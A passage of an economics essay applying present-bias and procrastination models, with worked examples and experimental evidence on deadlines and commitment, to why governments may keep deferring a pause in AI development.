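If the danger grows gradually and the planner can see it, present bias delays the pause but doesn't prevent it. Suppose deferring to the next threshold causes harm of 1 at the first threshold, 2 at the second, and so on. With the pause still costing 10 and β at 0.7, the naive planner defers four times, for a total harm of 10. It pauses at the fifth threshold, where deferring again would cause harm of 5.

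### Putting off a good pause for a better one

When only one kind of pause is available, a greater danger makes deferral less likely. *Choice and Procrastination* shows that this can change when there are several, because the planner chooses the one with the best long-run result and may then find it too burdensome to start today.

Suppose there is enough political support for only one pause. A modest pause costs 4 and prevents harm of 3 per threshold. If it were the only option, a naive planner with β = 0.7 would start it at once. A more ambitious pause costs 10 and prevents harm of 4 per threshold. Over twenty thresholds the modest pause has a net benefit of 56 and the ambitious one 70, so the planner prefers the ambitious pause. But the planner puts it off, because the harm it prevents per threshold is below 4.29, the limit for starting at once. When the planner decides, it values the modest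 pause at 38, the ambitious pause at 46 if it starts now, and the ambitious pause at 46.2 if it starts at the next threshold. As long as the planner looks twenty thresholds ahead, it always prefers to start the ambitious pause at the next threshold, and neither pause begins.

O'Donoghue and Rabin give a similar example about retirement. A saver has $10,000 in an account that pays 1 per cent interest and could easily move it to one that pays 6 per cent. Because the decision matters so much, the saver plans to look for an account that pays 6.2 per cent, and may leave the money at 1 per cent for years. Their result suggests that advice to save political support for a later, better pause could lead to repeated deferral. This applies only to planners who are at least partly naive, since an extra option would not make a fully sophisticated planner defer forever.

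### What experiments with deadlines found

Economists have tested procrastination mainly on students, with tasks that take hours. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) paid 278 students at New York University to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words. The students chose when to work, and a list usually took less than an hour. One group had a week to sort a single list for $20, and another had two weeks to sort up to three lists for $15 each.

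Some students faced only the final deadline, and others could also set themselves earlier ones. A third set, all with three lists, had to meet evenly spaced deadlines. Students who missed a deadline lost the payment for that list. A person without present bias would gain nothing from an earlier deadline, but 31 per cent of the one-list students who could set one did so. Among the three-list students who had the option, 33 to 62 per cent set an earlier deadline for their first list, depending on the session.

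| Deadlines before the final one | Lists completed, one-list group | Lists completed, three-list group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Evenly spaced, set by the researchers | Not tested | 40.6% |
| Chosen by the students | 57.1% | 36.8% |

Deadlines did not reliably help. With one list, the apparent gain was small enough to be due to chance. With three lists, students who could choose deadlines completed significantly fewer lists than those without deadlines. Many started close to the deadline, made a mistake and had no time to correct it. Those who gave up on one list rarely tried the next.

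Bisin and Hyndman also used a survey to predict which students would set deadlines, and classified those students, about 42 per cent of the total, as present-biased. With a single list, the present-biased students finished later than the others, as the beta-delta model predicts, though about as many had finished by the end. With three lists, they did not delay more than the others, perhaps because repeated tasks prompted them to plan. A single large pause is more like the single list. Sorting words for $15 is very different from halting an industry, but if the result carries over to governments, they might procrastinate less over a series of smaller safeguards.

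The experiment is also a weak test of the fully naive planner. A naive student sees no need for a deadline, so a method that identifies bias by looking for students who want deadlines will tend to miss those who expect to act tomorrow and never do. Bisin and Hyndman acknowledge that naive students are hard to identify from their finishing dates.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether deadlines work. Bisin and Hyndman report that Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) found better performance with deadlines, while Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) found no benefit. When Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the data from the first of Ariely and Wertenbroch's two studies, the gain in students' final grades remained, but the gain on the tasks with the deadlines was not statistically significant.

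## What changes when the planner foresees its own deferral

A sophisticated planner knows it will still be biased at the next threshold, so it cannot assume, as a naive planner does, that it will pause then. To predict what it will do, economists treat the decision-maker at each date as a separate player in a game. For an AI pause, the players can be successive governments, each of which controls policy at one threshold and works out what later governments will do before choosing.

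Foresight does not make these governments less biased. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) points out that a sophisticated agent knows how much its successor will dislike a task, but does not take that dislike into account. It wants to leave the task to its successors as much as a naive agent does, and differs only in knowing which of them will do it.

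### Rising costs

In the example with four thresholds, pausing costs 3, 5, 8 or 13, β is 0.5, and the planner must pause by the last threshold. The solution works backwards from there.

| Threshold | Cost of pausing now | Result of deferring | How that cost seems now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | No later threshold | – | Pause |
| 3 | 8 | Pause at threshold 4 for 13 | 6.5 | Defer |
| 2 | 5 | Pause at threshold 4 for 13 | 6.5 | Pause |
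| 1 | 3 | Pause at threshold 2 for 5 | 2.5 | Defer |

The second government pauses because it knows that the third would not. The first government knows that the second will pause, so it defers. The loss from pausing is therefore 5, compared with 13 for the naive planner and 3 for an unbiased one.

Foresight limits how much a sophisticated planner can lose by deferring. It defers only if β times the eventual cost it predicts is less than the cost of pausing today. Because its prediction is correct, the eventual cost cannot be more than today's cost divided by β, which here is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for tasks with any number of steps, a sophisticated planner's cost is never more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost. A naive planner's cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

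But the planner's foresight has to be fairly accurate. Sarver solves the same example for planners who have a true β of 0.5 but different beliefs about their future β.

| Belief about future β | Threshold at which the planner pauses |
|---|---|
| From 0.5 (correct) to just under 0.615 | Second |
| From 0.615 to just under 0.625 | First |
| From 0.625 to 1 (fully naive) | Fourth |

A planner who expects a β of 0.65 knows that it is biased, but still does as badly as one who expects no bias. Kleinberg and colleagues show that planners who underestimate their bias can do as badly as naive ones, while there is a limit to how badly planners can do if they overestimate it.

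The timing also depends on the number of thresholds. If there were a fifth, with a cost of 21, the fourth government would defer, the third would pause, the second would defer, and the first would pause at once at a cost of 3. The fifth threshold brings the pause forward even though no government waits for it. Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, shows that an unused extra opportunity can make a sophisticated person act earlier and a naive person act later. In the four-threshold example, a naive planner would pause immediately if the second threshold did not exist, because 3 is less than half of 8. With the second threshold available, it waits to pause at a cost of 5, but ends up pausing at a cost of 13.

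Sarver finds this alternating pattern strange and possibly unrealistic. He attributes it partly to the fixed list of dates and costs, and notes that a later model with uncertainty and no final date produces a steadier rule for when to act. The prediction that foresight shortens the delay is therefore more reliable than the prediction that the pause will come at the second threshold.

### Counting on a successor when costs are steady

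In the other example, where a pause always costs 10 and each threshold of delay causes expected harm of 3, a government with β = 0.7 will accept one threshold of delay but not two. If it expects the next government to pause, it defers. If it expects the next government to defer and the one after that to pause, it pauses immediately.

Two patterns fit these numbers. Either the governments at odd-numbered thresholds would pause, or those at even-numbered thresholds would. Each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that no government would gain by acting differently while the others kept to it. The total loss is 10 in the first, where the pause comes immediately, and 13 in the second, where it comes one threshold later.

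The costs, the danger and the bias are the same in both cases. The only difference is the governments' shared expectation about whose turn it is to pause. The first government can count on the second to pause only if the second believes that the third would defer.

A final deadline would determine when governments pause, because they could work backward from it, but an AI pause has no such deadline. If governments had to pause by threshold 20, those at thresholds 20, 18, 16 and so on down to 2 would be willing to pause, so the pause would come at threshold 2. If the deadline were threshold 19, the pause would come at threshold 1.

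O'Donoghue and Rabin mention another equilibrium, in which every government pauses with the same probability. With these numbers the probability is 70 per cent, which makes each government indifferent between pausing and waiting. The chance that the first two governments both defer is 9 per cent, and the chance that the first four all do is below 1 per cent.

For a sophisticated planner, the total harm from waiting must stay below 4.29 if chance plays no part. For a naive planner, that limit applies only to each deferral separately. With harm of 1 per threshold, sophisticated governments might wait for up to four thresholds.

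This result depends on all the governments expecting the same equilibrium. Sarver describes what happens if they do not. Suppose that governments at odd-numbered thresholds expect those at even-numbered thresholds to pause, and vice versa. Every government understands its bias, but each expects the next one to act, and the pause never comes. The usual assumption that beliefs about any future date stay the same over time excludes this case. That assumption is more plausible for one person than for a series of governments led by different parties. Besides recognising their bias, such governments might need to agree on who should act. An announced date could help them agree, even with no penalty for missing it.

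### A pause that later governments must maintain

In both examples, one government pauses and the others have nothing left to do. But a pause that lasts until developers meet safety conditions could outlive the government that started it. Each new government would then have to decide whether to continue it.

Karp and Tsur (2008), in *Time perspective and climate change policy*, study a similar problem. In their model, each policymaker in a succession either pays to stabilise greenhouse gases or carries on as usual, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that permanently reduces income. The policymakers discount future wellbeing at a rate that starts at 3 per cent a year, falls to 1 per cent after 30 years and then approaches zero. These are not beta-delta preferences, but they also make the policymakers' plans inconsistent over time. Karp and Tsur set the chance of a catastrophe within a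 century at 15.3 per cent if every policymaker carries on as usual and 0.5 per cent if every policymaker stabilises.

Policymakers in this model are more willing to act if they expect their successors to act as well. Preventing an increase in risk today has a lasting benefit if later policymakers will keep the risk stable, but achieves much less if they will let it rise anyway. For some costs, therefore, there is one equilibrium in which everybody stabilises and another in which nobody does. For some of these costs, there are also equilibria in which policymakers carry on as usual for a while and then stabilise permanently.

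In one of Karp and Tsur's cases, a catastrophe would reduce income by 20 per cent and the economy grows by 1 per cent a year. Stabilising and not stabilising are both possible outcomes if stabilising costs between 9.9 and 17.8 per cent of the income at risk, or about 2 to 3.6 per cent of all income. A policymaker who could choose one policy for all its successors would stabilise at any cost up to about 17.1 per cent of the income at risk. Policymakers who cannot bind their successors may therefore fail to stabilise when it is worth the cost, as it is over most of the range, or may stabilise when the cost is above 17.1 per cent and it is not worthwhile.

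An unreliable successor can thus make a government more or less willing to start a pause. A government that can complete the pause alone has a reason to act before a successor delays it, but if later governments must maintain the pause, it may decide that starting one is pointless.

### When foresight leads a planner to act too soon

Foresight can be harmful when the planner is tempted to act rather than wait. Suppose a developer can release a powerful capability only once and benefits immediately. The benefit rises as safeguards improve, from 3 at the first threshold to 5, 8 and 13 at the next three. O'Donoghue and Rabin use these numbers for someone with a coupon for one film, who can see a mediocre film this week or wait for better ones.

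With β = 0.5, the naive developer waits at the first two thresholds because it expects to wait for 13, which seems worth 6.5. At the third threshold, it prefers 8 now and releases. A sophisticated developer knows that it would release at the third threshold. It would therefore release at the second, because 5 now is worth more than half of 8. Knowing this too, it releases at the first, because 3 now is worth more than half of 5.

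| Planner | Pause with rising costs | Release with rising benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | First threshold, cost 3 | Fourth threshold, benefit 13 |
| Naive (β = 0.5) | Fourth threshold, cost 13 | Third threshold, benefit 8 |
| Sophisticated (β = 0.5) | Second threshold, cost 5 | First threshold, benefit 3 |

Even a slight bias can have this effect. If β is 0.95 and the benefit grows by 5 per cent at each threshold, a sophisticated developer takes a benefit of 3 at the start instead of waiting 30 thresholds for 13, whereas a naive developer waits until one threshold before the end.

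Foresight can also make a planner pause too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, acting brings an immediate loss of 3, 8 or 13 on three successive dates and later gains of 12, 18 or 18. The gains from an AI pause might rise over time because safety researchers would have better models to study. The second date is best, with a net benefit of 10. But on reaching that date, a planner with β = 0.5 would put the pause off until the third, for a net benefit of 5. A sophisticated planner foresees this and pauses at the first date, for a net benefit of 9. Pausing earlier than is ideal may therefore be sensible if one delay is likely to lead to another.

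On tasks with several stages, expecting a later delay can have the opposite effect. The following numbers illustrate a case that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. A planner with β = 0.5 can start a pause now at a loss of 10, then complete it at the next threshold at a further loss of 1, or one threshold later at a further loss of 1.9. Otherwise it must carry out the whole pause later at a loss of 21.8. The naive planner starts now, delays the small final stage and loses a total of 11.9. The sophisticated planner foresees that delay, so it values the loss from starting now at 10.95 and the loss from waiting at 10.9. It therefore waits and loses 21.8.

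### An experiment that contradicts the prediction

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for a single task, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive person with the same β. The naive person compares acting now with acting on the best future date. The sophisticated person compares acting now with acting when they actually will, so waiting never looks better to them than it does to the naive person.

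Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, tested this with students at Royal Holloway. The students could put 20 letters into envelopes on one Tuesday, 35 the next Tuesday or 60 the Tuesday after that. Whichever date they chose, they received £8 one week after the last date. Of the 125 students with usable data, 49 were present-biased in a separate set of choices about money. Cerrone and Lades classified 31 of these 49 as sophisticated because they said they delayed things they should do promptly, and the other 18 as naive because they said they did not.

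The naive students finished earlier, with about 72 per cent doing the task on the first Tuesday, compared with 39 per cent of the sophisticated students. Cerrone and Lades suggest that habit may explain the difference. People who often procrastinate may come to know it and still keep doing it. Among the sophisticated students, 97 per cent said they had recently put something off, compared with 56 per cent of the naive ones.

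The result is weak evidence against the theory because the sophisticated students were also more biased, with an average β of 0.65 against 0.75 for the naive students. If the trip to the task felt like another ten letters' work, the theory would predict that a sophisticated student with a β of 0.65 would go on the second Tuesday and a naive one with a β of 0.75 on the first. The "naive" students also weren't especially wrong about themselves, since they expected to finish, on average, at date 1.39 and finished at date 1.44. Measuring bias with money may have added to the problem. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) showed that estimates can go wrong if researchers assume that people are equally aware of their bias about effort and money.

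Some people show no tendency to put off unpleasant work. In *Task completion without commitment* (2024), 50 of 82 participants made consistent choices in every test. Of those 50, 29 always did the task on the first day when they could, however much extra effort it took. The beta-delta model can fit such early completion only with a β above 1.

### What binding is worth

A sophisticated planner can see the value of making a later deferral impossible. Before the first threshold, all the costs and benefits in the examples lie in the future, so β multiplies each of them. The gain from preventing the deferral is therefore β times the difference in value between the best outcome and the one that would otherwise happen.

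| Decision and planner (β = 0.5) | Actual gain from binding | Gain the planner expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, sophisticated | 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1 | 1 |
| Pause, naive | 0.5 × (13 − 3) = 5 | 0 |
| Release, sophisticated | 0.5 × (13 − 3) = 5 | 5 |
| Release, naive | 0.5 × (13 − 8) = 2.5 | 0 |

The naive planner expects to gain nothing because it believes it will choose the best date anyway, but when the decision is about a pause, it has the most to gain of any planner.

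The sophisticated planner has to commit to the pause before the first threshold. Once that threshold arrives, the planner would rather leave the pause to the second government, which will carry it out, so commitment no longer has any value. When the decision is about a release, commitment is still attractive at the first threshold, where a guarantee of waiting for the fourth is worth 0.5 × 13 − 3 = 3.5.

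The commitment doesn't have to cover every date. If a rule prevented only the third government from releasing the capability, the second would wait, because half of 13 is more than 5 now. The first would wait too. Kleinberg and colleagues show more generally that removing a small share of a planner's options can greatly improve the result when sophisticated planners would otherwise take rewards too soon.

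Setting up a commitment usually has a cost. In the pause example, where the planner knows all the costs in advance, the sophisticated planner would accept a cost of up to 1 to bind itself before the first threshold, while the naive planner would accept no cost for a commitment worth 5.

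## Why planners who would gain from binding themselves rarely ask for it

Most planners probably fall between complete naivete and complete sophistication. A government that has already put off several promises may know that it tends to delay and still expect to do better next time. In the beta-delta model, such a planner is partly naive, with a β̂ between its true β and 1. When the cost of a pause is steady, a partly naive planner either pauses as soon as a sophisticated one would or never pauses.

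### How a small misjudgement leads to endless deferral

In the steady-cost example, a pause causes a loss of 10, each threshold of delay causes expected harm of 3, and β is 0.7. The planner accepts one threshold of delay but not two, so its choice depends on what it expects its successor to do. It believes the successor will compare a loss of 10 from pausing with a loss of β̂ × (10 + 3) from waiting, and will pause at once if β̂ is above 10/13, about 0.77.

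A planner with a β̂ of 0.8 expects the next government to pause, so it defers. The next government has the same bias and belief, so it defers too, and the pause never comes. A fully naive planner would do the same. If β̂ is between 0.7 and 0.77, the planner realises that its successor might also wait, and the pause comes at the first or second threshold, as it would with a fully sophisticated planner.

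With a β̂ of 0.775, the planner recognises three-quarters of its bias but is still on the wrong side of this cut-off and defers forever.

O'Donoghue and Rabin give a general rule for a single task. The planner never acts if it thinks that its future self will tolerate at least one period less of delay than it tolerates today. If d is the longest delay it accepts today, measured in thresholds, it defers for ever when

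β̂ > c/(c + dh).

| Expected harm per threshold (h) | Longest delay accepted today (d) | Belief above which the pause never comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 thresholds | 0.714 |
| 2 | 2 thresholds | 0.714 |
| 3 | 1 threshold | 0.769 |
| 4.2 | 1 threshold | 0.704 |

When the harm is 4.2, the planner only just prefers to wait, and misjudging its future β by 0.005 is enough to keep it waiting. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any misjudgement, however small, causes endless delay on some task. They also prove that, for any given task worth doing, a person whose belief is close enough to the truth will act. Sarver explains that both results can hold because the safe margin of error depends on the task, and no single margin is safe for every task.

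### What binding seems to be worth

Before the first threshold, a sophisticated planner expects to pause at most one threshold late, losing 13 instead of 10. If it expects that delay, it values a guarantee of a prompt pause at 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. If it expects to pause promptly anyway, the guarantee is worth nothing to it. The planner with a β̂ of 0.8 expects to pause on time, so it sees no gain from binding itself. If it then deferred ten times before something forced it to pause, a guarantee would have been worth 0.7 × 30 = 21.

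Commitments also take money and effort to set up, and they remove the freedom to respond to events. Laibson (2015) argues in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that these drawbacks often outweigh the benefits people expect. He counts as commitments only arrangements that restrict choices and offer nothing else, which excludes a pension with tax advantages. By that definition, he finds that markets have produced very little commitment without help from behavioural economists or their students.

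In Laibson's main example, someone with a β of 0.7 has an hour-long job to do, and each day of delay costs $5. The hour itself costs between $0 and $40, depending on what else the person could be doing that day, and averages $20. The best available commitment is to do the job on the first day, however busy that day turns out to be, at an expected cost of $20. Laibson's equations imply that a sophisticated person who stays free to choose the day can expect to lose about $16, and a person with no bias about $15. The bias costs the sophisticated person only about $1, while the deadline would take away the chance to wait for a quiet day.

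A free commitment is attractive in this model if the cost of the job varies little enough from day to day, but demand almost disappears if the commitment costs $5 to set up. Partial naivete reduces demand further. When the cost of the job hardly varies and β̂ is 0.85, a set-up cost of $3.53 eliminates demand. The cost of an AI pause may also vary, for example because rivals slow down or an accident changes public opinion, and a government that bound itself to a date could not wait for that cost to fall.

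Naive people can still end up bound without wanting to be. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes people who join organisations because earlier members have done well, without working out why. If the organisation's restrictions caused that success, new members still benefit from them. A government might similarly copy a regulator that had worked well abroad, even if it did not think it needed one.

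### How far people misjudge themselves

Gym memberships give some of the best-known evidence of overconfidence. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. Those who chose a contract with a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit. A ten-visit pass at $10 a visit would have saved them an average of $600 over their membership.

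Gym users predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.17, and members with monthly contracts waited more than two months after their last visit before cancelling. A sophisticated person might choose the flat fee deliberately, because it makes each further visit free, but that does not explain either finding. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, though people may have overestimated their future efficiency rather than their self-control. Pressure from sales staff could explain many of the other findings, but not the mistaken predictions.

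Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, compared predictions with behaviour more directly. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when the work was immediate. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of about 0.83. In one version of their abstract, Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their bias.

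Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found a stronger bias and more awareness of it among 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked members to predict their attendance at different rates of pay per visit, then paid some of them at those rates and counted the visits. They estimated an average β of 0.55 and β̂ of 0.84.

Neither estimate comes from a government, but together they show why both β and β̂ matter. In the pause example, a planner with a β of 0.83 would pause at once even if it were fully naive, since the perceived burden of waiting would be 0.83 × 13 = 10.8. With a bias that mild, the planner would defer only if the harm per threshold were below about 2. A planner with a β of 0.55 would accept two thresholds of delay, and would defer endlessly if its β̂ were above 10/16, or about 0.63. A β̂ of 0.84 is well above that, so the planner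 would never pause.

### When people do accept a commitment

A 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch was the standard evidence on deadlines for two decades, but it is no longer usable. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), describes the 2002 paper's first study, in which executives on a course at MIT had three short papers to write. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, while members of the other class set their own and lost 1 per cent of the grade for each day they were late. In the second study, 60 people proofread three documents. Those with evenly spaced deadlines reportedly made 136 corrections on average, and those with only a final deadline made 71.

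Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the second study and found that deadlines made almost no difference. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined spreadsheets that Hyndman had received from Ariely's email address in 2006. Of the 20 people with only a final deadline, 18 matched another participant exactly in the number of corrections they made on each of the three documents. Simonsohn and his colleagues concluded that someone had tampered with the data from both studies.

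In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said that he could not resolve them from his records. The journal retracted the paper in September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026), so neither of its studies still counts as evidence that deadlines help. Wertenbroch, who according to Simonsohn and colleagues never had access to the data, asked for the retraction. The replication did not show that self-imposed deadlines helped, but Wertenbroch pointed out that people in it still wanted to set them.

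Weak penalties are one reason a commitment might fail. For *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered new accounts to some of the 913 low-income people in her sample. One account required regular deposits, and customers who stopped making them paid a penalty they had chosen themselves. About 27 per cent of those offered this account signed up. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, but 55 per cent of those who opened an account defaulted and paid roughly a day's wage.

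Most customers either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. John argues that bad luck would have produced a wider spread of stopping points, and that many people had probably chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. Her model predicts this mistake. A partly naive saver chooses the smallest penalty they expect to work, but it is too small because they underestimate how tempted they will be to stop. The more sophisticated savers in her sample were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less.

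In the pause example, a weak penalty can be worse than none. A planner with a β of 0.7 and a β̂ of 0.75 would normally pause by the second threshold. Suppose it introduces an immediate penalty of 0.3 for each deferral. It expects its successor to put the cost of waiting at 0.3 + 0.75 × 13 = 10.05, just over the cost of pausing, so it is now confident that the successor will pause. But the planner puts its own cost of waiting at only 0.3 + 0.7 × 13 = 9.4, so it accepts the penalty and defers. Each later government does the same. A penalty of 0.9 would have been enough to make the first government pause.

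Stronger penalties can work. John's survey describes an experiment in which data-entry workers could accept a contract that halved their day's pay if they missed a target. They chose cautious targets and met them 97 per cent of the time. By contrast, 34 per cent of smokers who had staked their savings on giving up passed a nicotine test six months later.

Choosing a commitment is also weaker evidence of foresight than economists once assumed. Carrera and colleagues offered gym members either an unconditional $80 or $80 only if they made a set number of visits over the next four weeks. The conditional offer has no financial advantage, so it should appeal only to people who want to bind themselves. Yet 64 per cent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12, and 32 per cent when it was 16.

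However, 27 to 34 per cent also chose contracts that paid them only if they went to the gym less often than the target. According to Carrera and colleagues, about half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. Few people can have needed both, so some probably accepted because they misjudged the offers. Whether people accepted had little to do with their actual or perceived bias. On average, those who accepted lost $8 to $19, depending on the target, partly because many missed it.

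The researchers also showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at their gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This lowered the average β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78 but reduced demand for contracts to exercise more. Carrera and colleagues had predicted this, because people who understand their bias better also expect to be more likely to miss the target and lose the money. A planner that refuses a commitment may therefore be naive, or it may know that the commitment on offer is too weak to help.

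### What carries over to governments

Unlike gym members, officials can learn about themselves by looking up what earlier ministers promised, asking forecasters for the odds of a pause and listening to critics. One peer reminded British ministers of their missing AI bill. Such reminders may correct a government's view of itself, but the gym experiment suggests they may not correct it enough. Even after members had seen their own records, their average β̂ was well above their true β, and above the cut-off of 0.77 in the pause example.

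Planners also learn little from a record of deferrals if each one seems to have a special cause. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose patience varies at random and who overestimate how often they will be patient. A fully naive borrower in the beta-delta model keeps meeting evidence that contradicts their belief, but these borrowers already expect some impatient periods, so one more need not change their minds. A government could similarly attribute each deferral to a bad year, and a newly elected one could blame its predecessors.

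Politicians also have a reason to promise a pause whatever they believe about their own future self-control. They get credit for the promise at once, while the burden of the pause comes later and may fall on someone else. People in the experiments risked their own money when they accepted a commitment, but a minister who announces a future pause may risk very little. The promise could also be insincere, and even a sincere one does not reveal β̂, because it mixes what the government wants to do with what it expects to do.

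Carrera and colleagues distinguish consistent, sophisticated and partly naive planners by measuring what people want to do, expect to do and actually do. All three match for a consistent planner. A sophisticated planner predicts its behaviour correctly but wishes it were different, while a partly naive one also gets the prediction wrong. To apply this to a government, an observer would need an official forecast as well as a promise. Ministers could publish how likely they are to pause when a given threshold is reached, and how likely they are to meet smaller deadlines along the way. After several deadlines had passed, anyone could compare the forecasts with the record. The British minister who could not confirm the timing of an AI bill avoided a false prediction, but gave no estimate that anyone could later check.

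Ministers might hesitate to publish a low probability of keeping their promise, since it would embarrass them and might encourage companies to ignore the promise. An independent body could make the forecast instead, but the forecast would then show that body's foresight and not necessarily the government's.

A penalty written in advance is better evidence if it is large enough to hurt when the pause is due. John's results suggest that a small penalty can be a sign of overconfidence. It also matters who can change the terms, since Anthropic was free to drop its own promise to pause.

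Setting money aside would be even more revealing, because the government would have to pay before the threshold arrived. For instance, it could pay into a fund to compensate companies for revenue lost during a pause. If it had already paid 3 of the 10, the remaining cost would be 7. Waiting one more threshold would then also seem to cost 0.7 × (7 + 3) = 7, so even a naive government would have nothing to gain by deferring.

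Before the first threshold, paying 3 into the fund immediately and 7 later seems to cost 3 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.9. A sophisticated government that expected to pause one threshold late without the fund would see a cost of 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, so it would contribute. A government that trusted its successor to pause on time would expect a cost of only 0.7 × 10 = 7 and would see no reason to pay early. The fund would work only if the government could not take the money back when it deferred. Otherwise, pausing would mean giving up the refund, which would raise the cost of pausing to 10 again.

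## Why a government might act as if it were present-biased

The examples so far have assumed that a government has a β of 0.7. The measured values of β, such as those for gym members, describe individuals deciding about their own time and effort. When a minister halts AI development, most of the losses fall on other people. Economists have therefore looked for reasons why a government could behave as if it were present-biased even if nobody in it is.

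### Losing office

A party that controls the budget today may not control it after the next election. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, show that this alone can produce beta-delta preferences. In their model, cutting pollution uses up money that the governing party could have spent on its own projects, while pollution harms the party equally whether or not it is in office. The result is

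β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ/b.

Here b is the weight a party gives to the cost of cutting pollution when it is in office. When it is out of office, that weight falls by Δ (unrelated to the discount factor δ), because its opponents would have decided how to spend the money. The probability that the party will be in office at a later date is p.

The formula comes from comparing the weight the governing party gives a cost today with the average weight it will give the same cost later. Today the weight is b. Later it will be b if the party holds office, which has probability p, and b − Δ if it doesn't, so the average is b − (1 − p)Δ. Dividing this by b gives β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ/b. If the party has an even chance of holding office later and Δ/b is 0.6, β is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

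In the pause example, a pause would cost the party 10 in government but only 4 in opposition, so a pause at a later threshold has an expected cost of 7. Avoiding the harm is worth 9.1 to the party at any date (the earlier 13 multiplied by 0.7). The party therefore values the pause at 9.1 − 7 = +2.1 in advance and at 9.1 − 10 = −0.9 on the day, as before.

The figures match those of a present-biased person, but for a different reason. The party does not neglect later harm, but expects that someone else may have to bear the burden of preventing it. In this example, turnover explains only why the party promises the pause. If the party were certain to stay in office, it would value the pause at −0.9 at both dates, so it would still refuse on the day but would not have endorsed the pause in advance.

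Turnover can also cause the delay itself if the pause could begin at any threshold, because waiting gives the party in power a chance to leave the burden of pausing to its opponents.

| Chance of holding office later (p) | Δ/b | β | Expected saving from leaving a pause of 10 until later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 4.5 |
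| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 4.5 |

If the party expects a pause at the next threshold, it defers whenever the saving is greater than the harm from waiting. Frequent changes of government reduce p, and polarisation increases Δ, because a party loses more when its opponents control the money. Both effects lower β. Harstad and Kessler add that Δ could measure corruption.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every later date, but elections usually come years apart. Suppose thresholds arrive every six months and delaying a pause by one threshold causes harm that the party values at 2.1. A government with eight thresholds left before an election would have to accept harm of 16.8 to gain an expected saving of 3, so it would pause at once. It would defer only if the election came before the next threshold. The winner, with a full term ahead, would then pause. For turnover to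 cause repeated deferral, the harm from delay over a whole term would have to be less than 3.

The effect also depends on the type of cost. A party's view of public money may depend on who spends it, but the revenue that AI companies lose during a pause isn't public money. If only 4 of the 10 came from the public budget, a later pause would have an expected cost of 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8, as if β were 0.88.

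Turnover in office is a poor explanation for the Labour government's delay over binding AI rules. A manifesto promise applies only if the party wins, so Labour had no reason to expect that its opponents would have to carry it out. Labour also postponed its AI bill within a year of taking office, when the next general election was not due until 2029.

### Serving voters who want the benefit now

Politicians may also be responding to present-biased voters. *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) models people who know they will be tempted to overspend and who lock away some of their savings.

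Suppose voters with a β of 0.7 have 100 to spend over two years, and that doubling their spending always adds the same amount of satisfaction. Beforehand, they want to spend 50 each year, so they lock away 50 until the second year. Once the first year begins, they would rather spend about 59 now and 41 later. However patient they are themselves, two candidates who want only to win the election will therefore both offer handouts paid for by government debt, which the voters must repay in the second year.

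Voters who foresee the handouts can lock away more. If the law limits debt to 20, they can lock away 70, receive the 20, and still spend 50 in each year. But this leaves them with less to spend in the first year before the handout, which increases their demand for handouts. If the debt limit is high enough, locking away more can't offset the handouts. Bisin and colleagues see this as an argument for balanced-budget rules in constitutions.

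A law requiring a pause at the next threshold would resemble savings locked away to prevent early spending. Voters might support the law in advance but, when the threshold arrived, elect a candidate who promised to suspend it. This explanation requires voters to be present-biased, but politicians could be perfectly patient.

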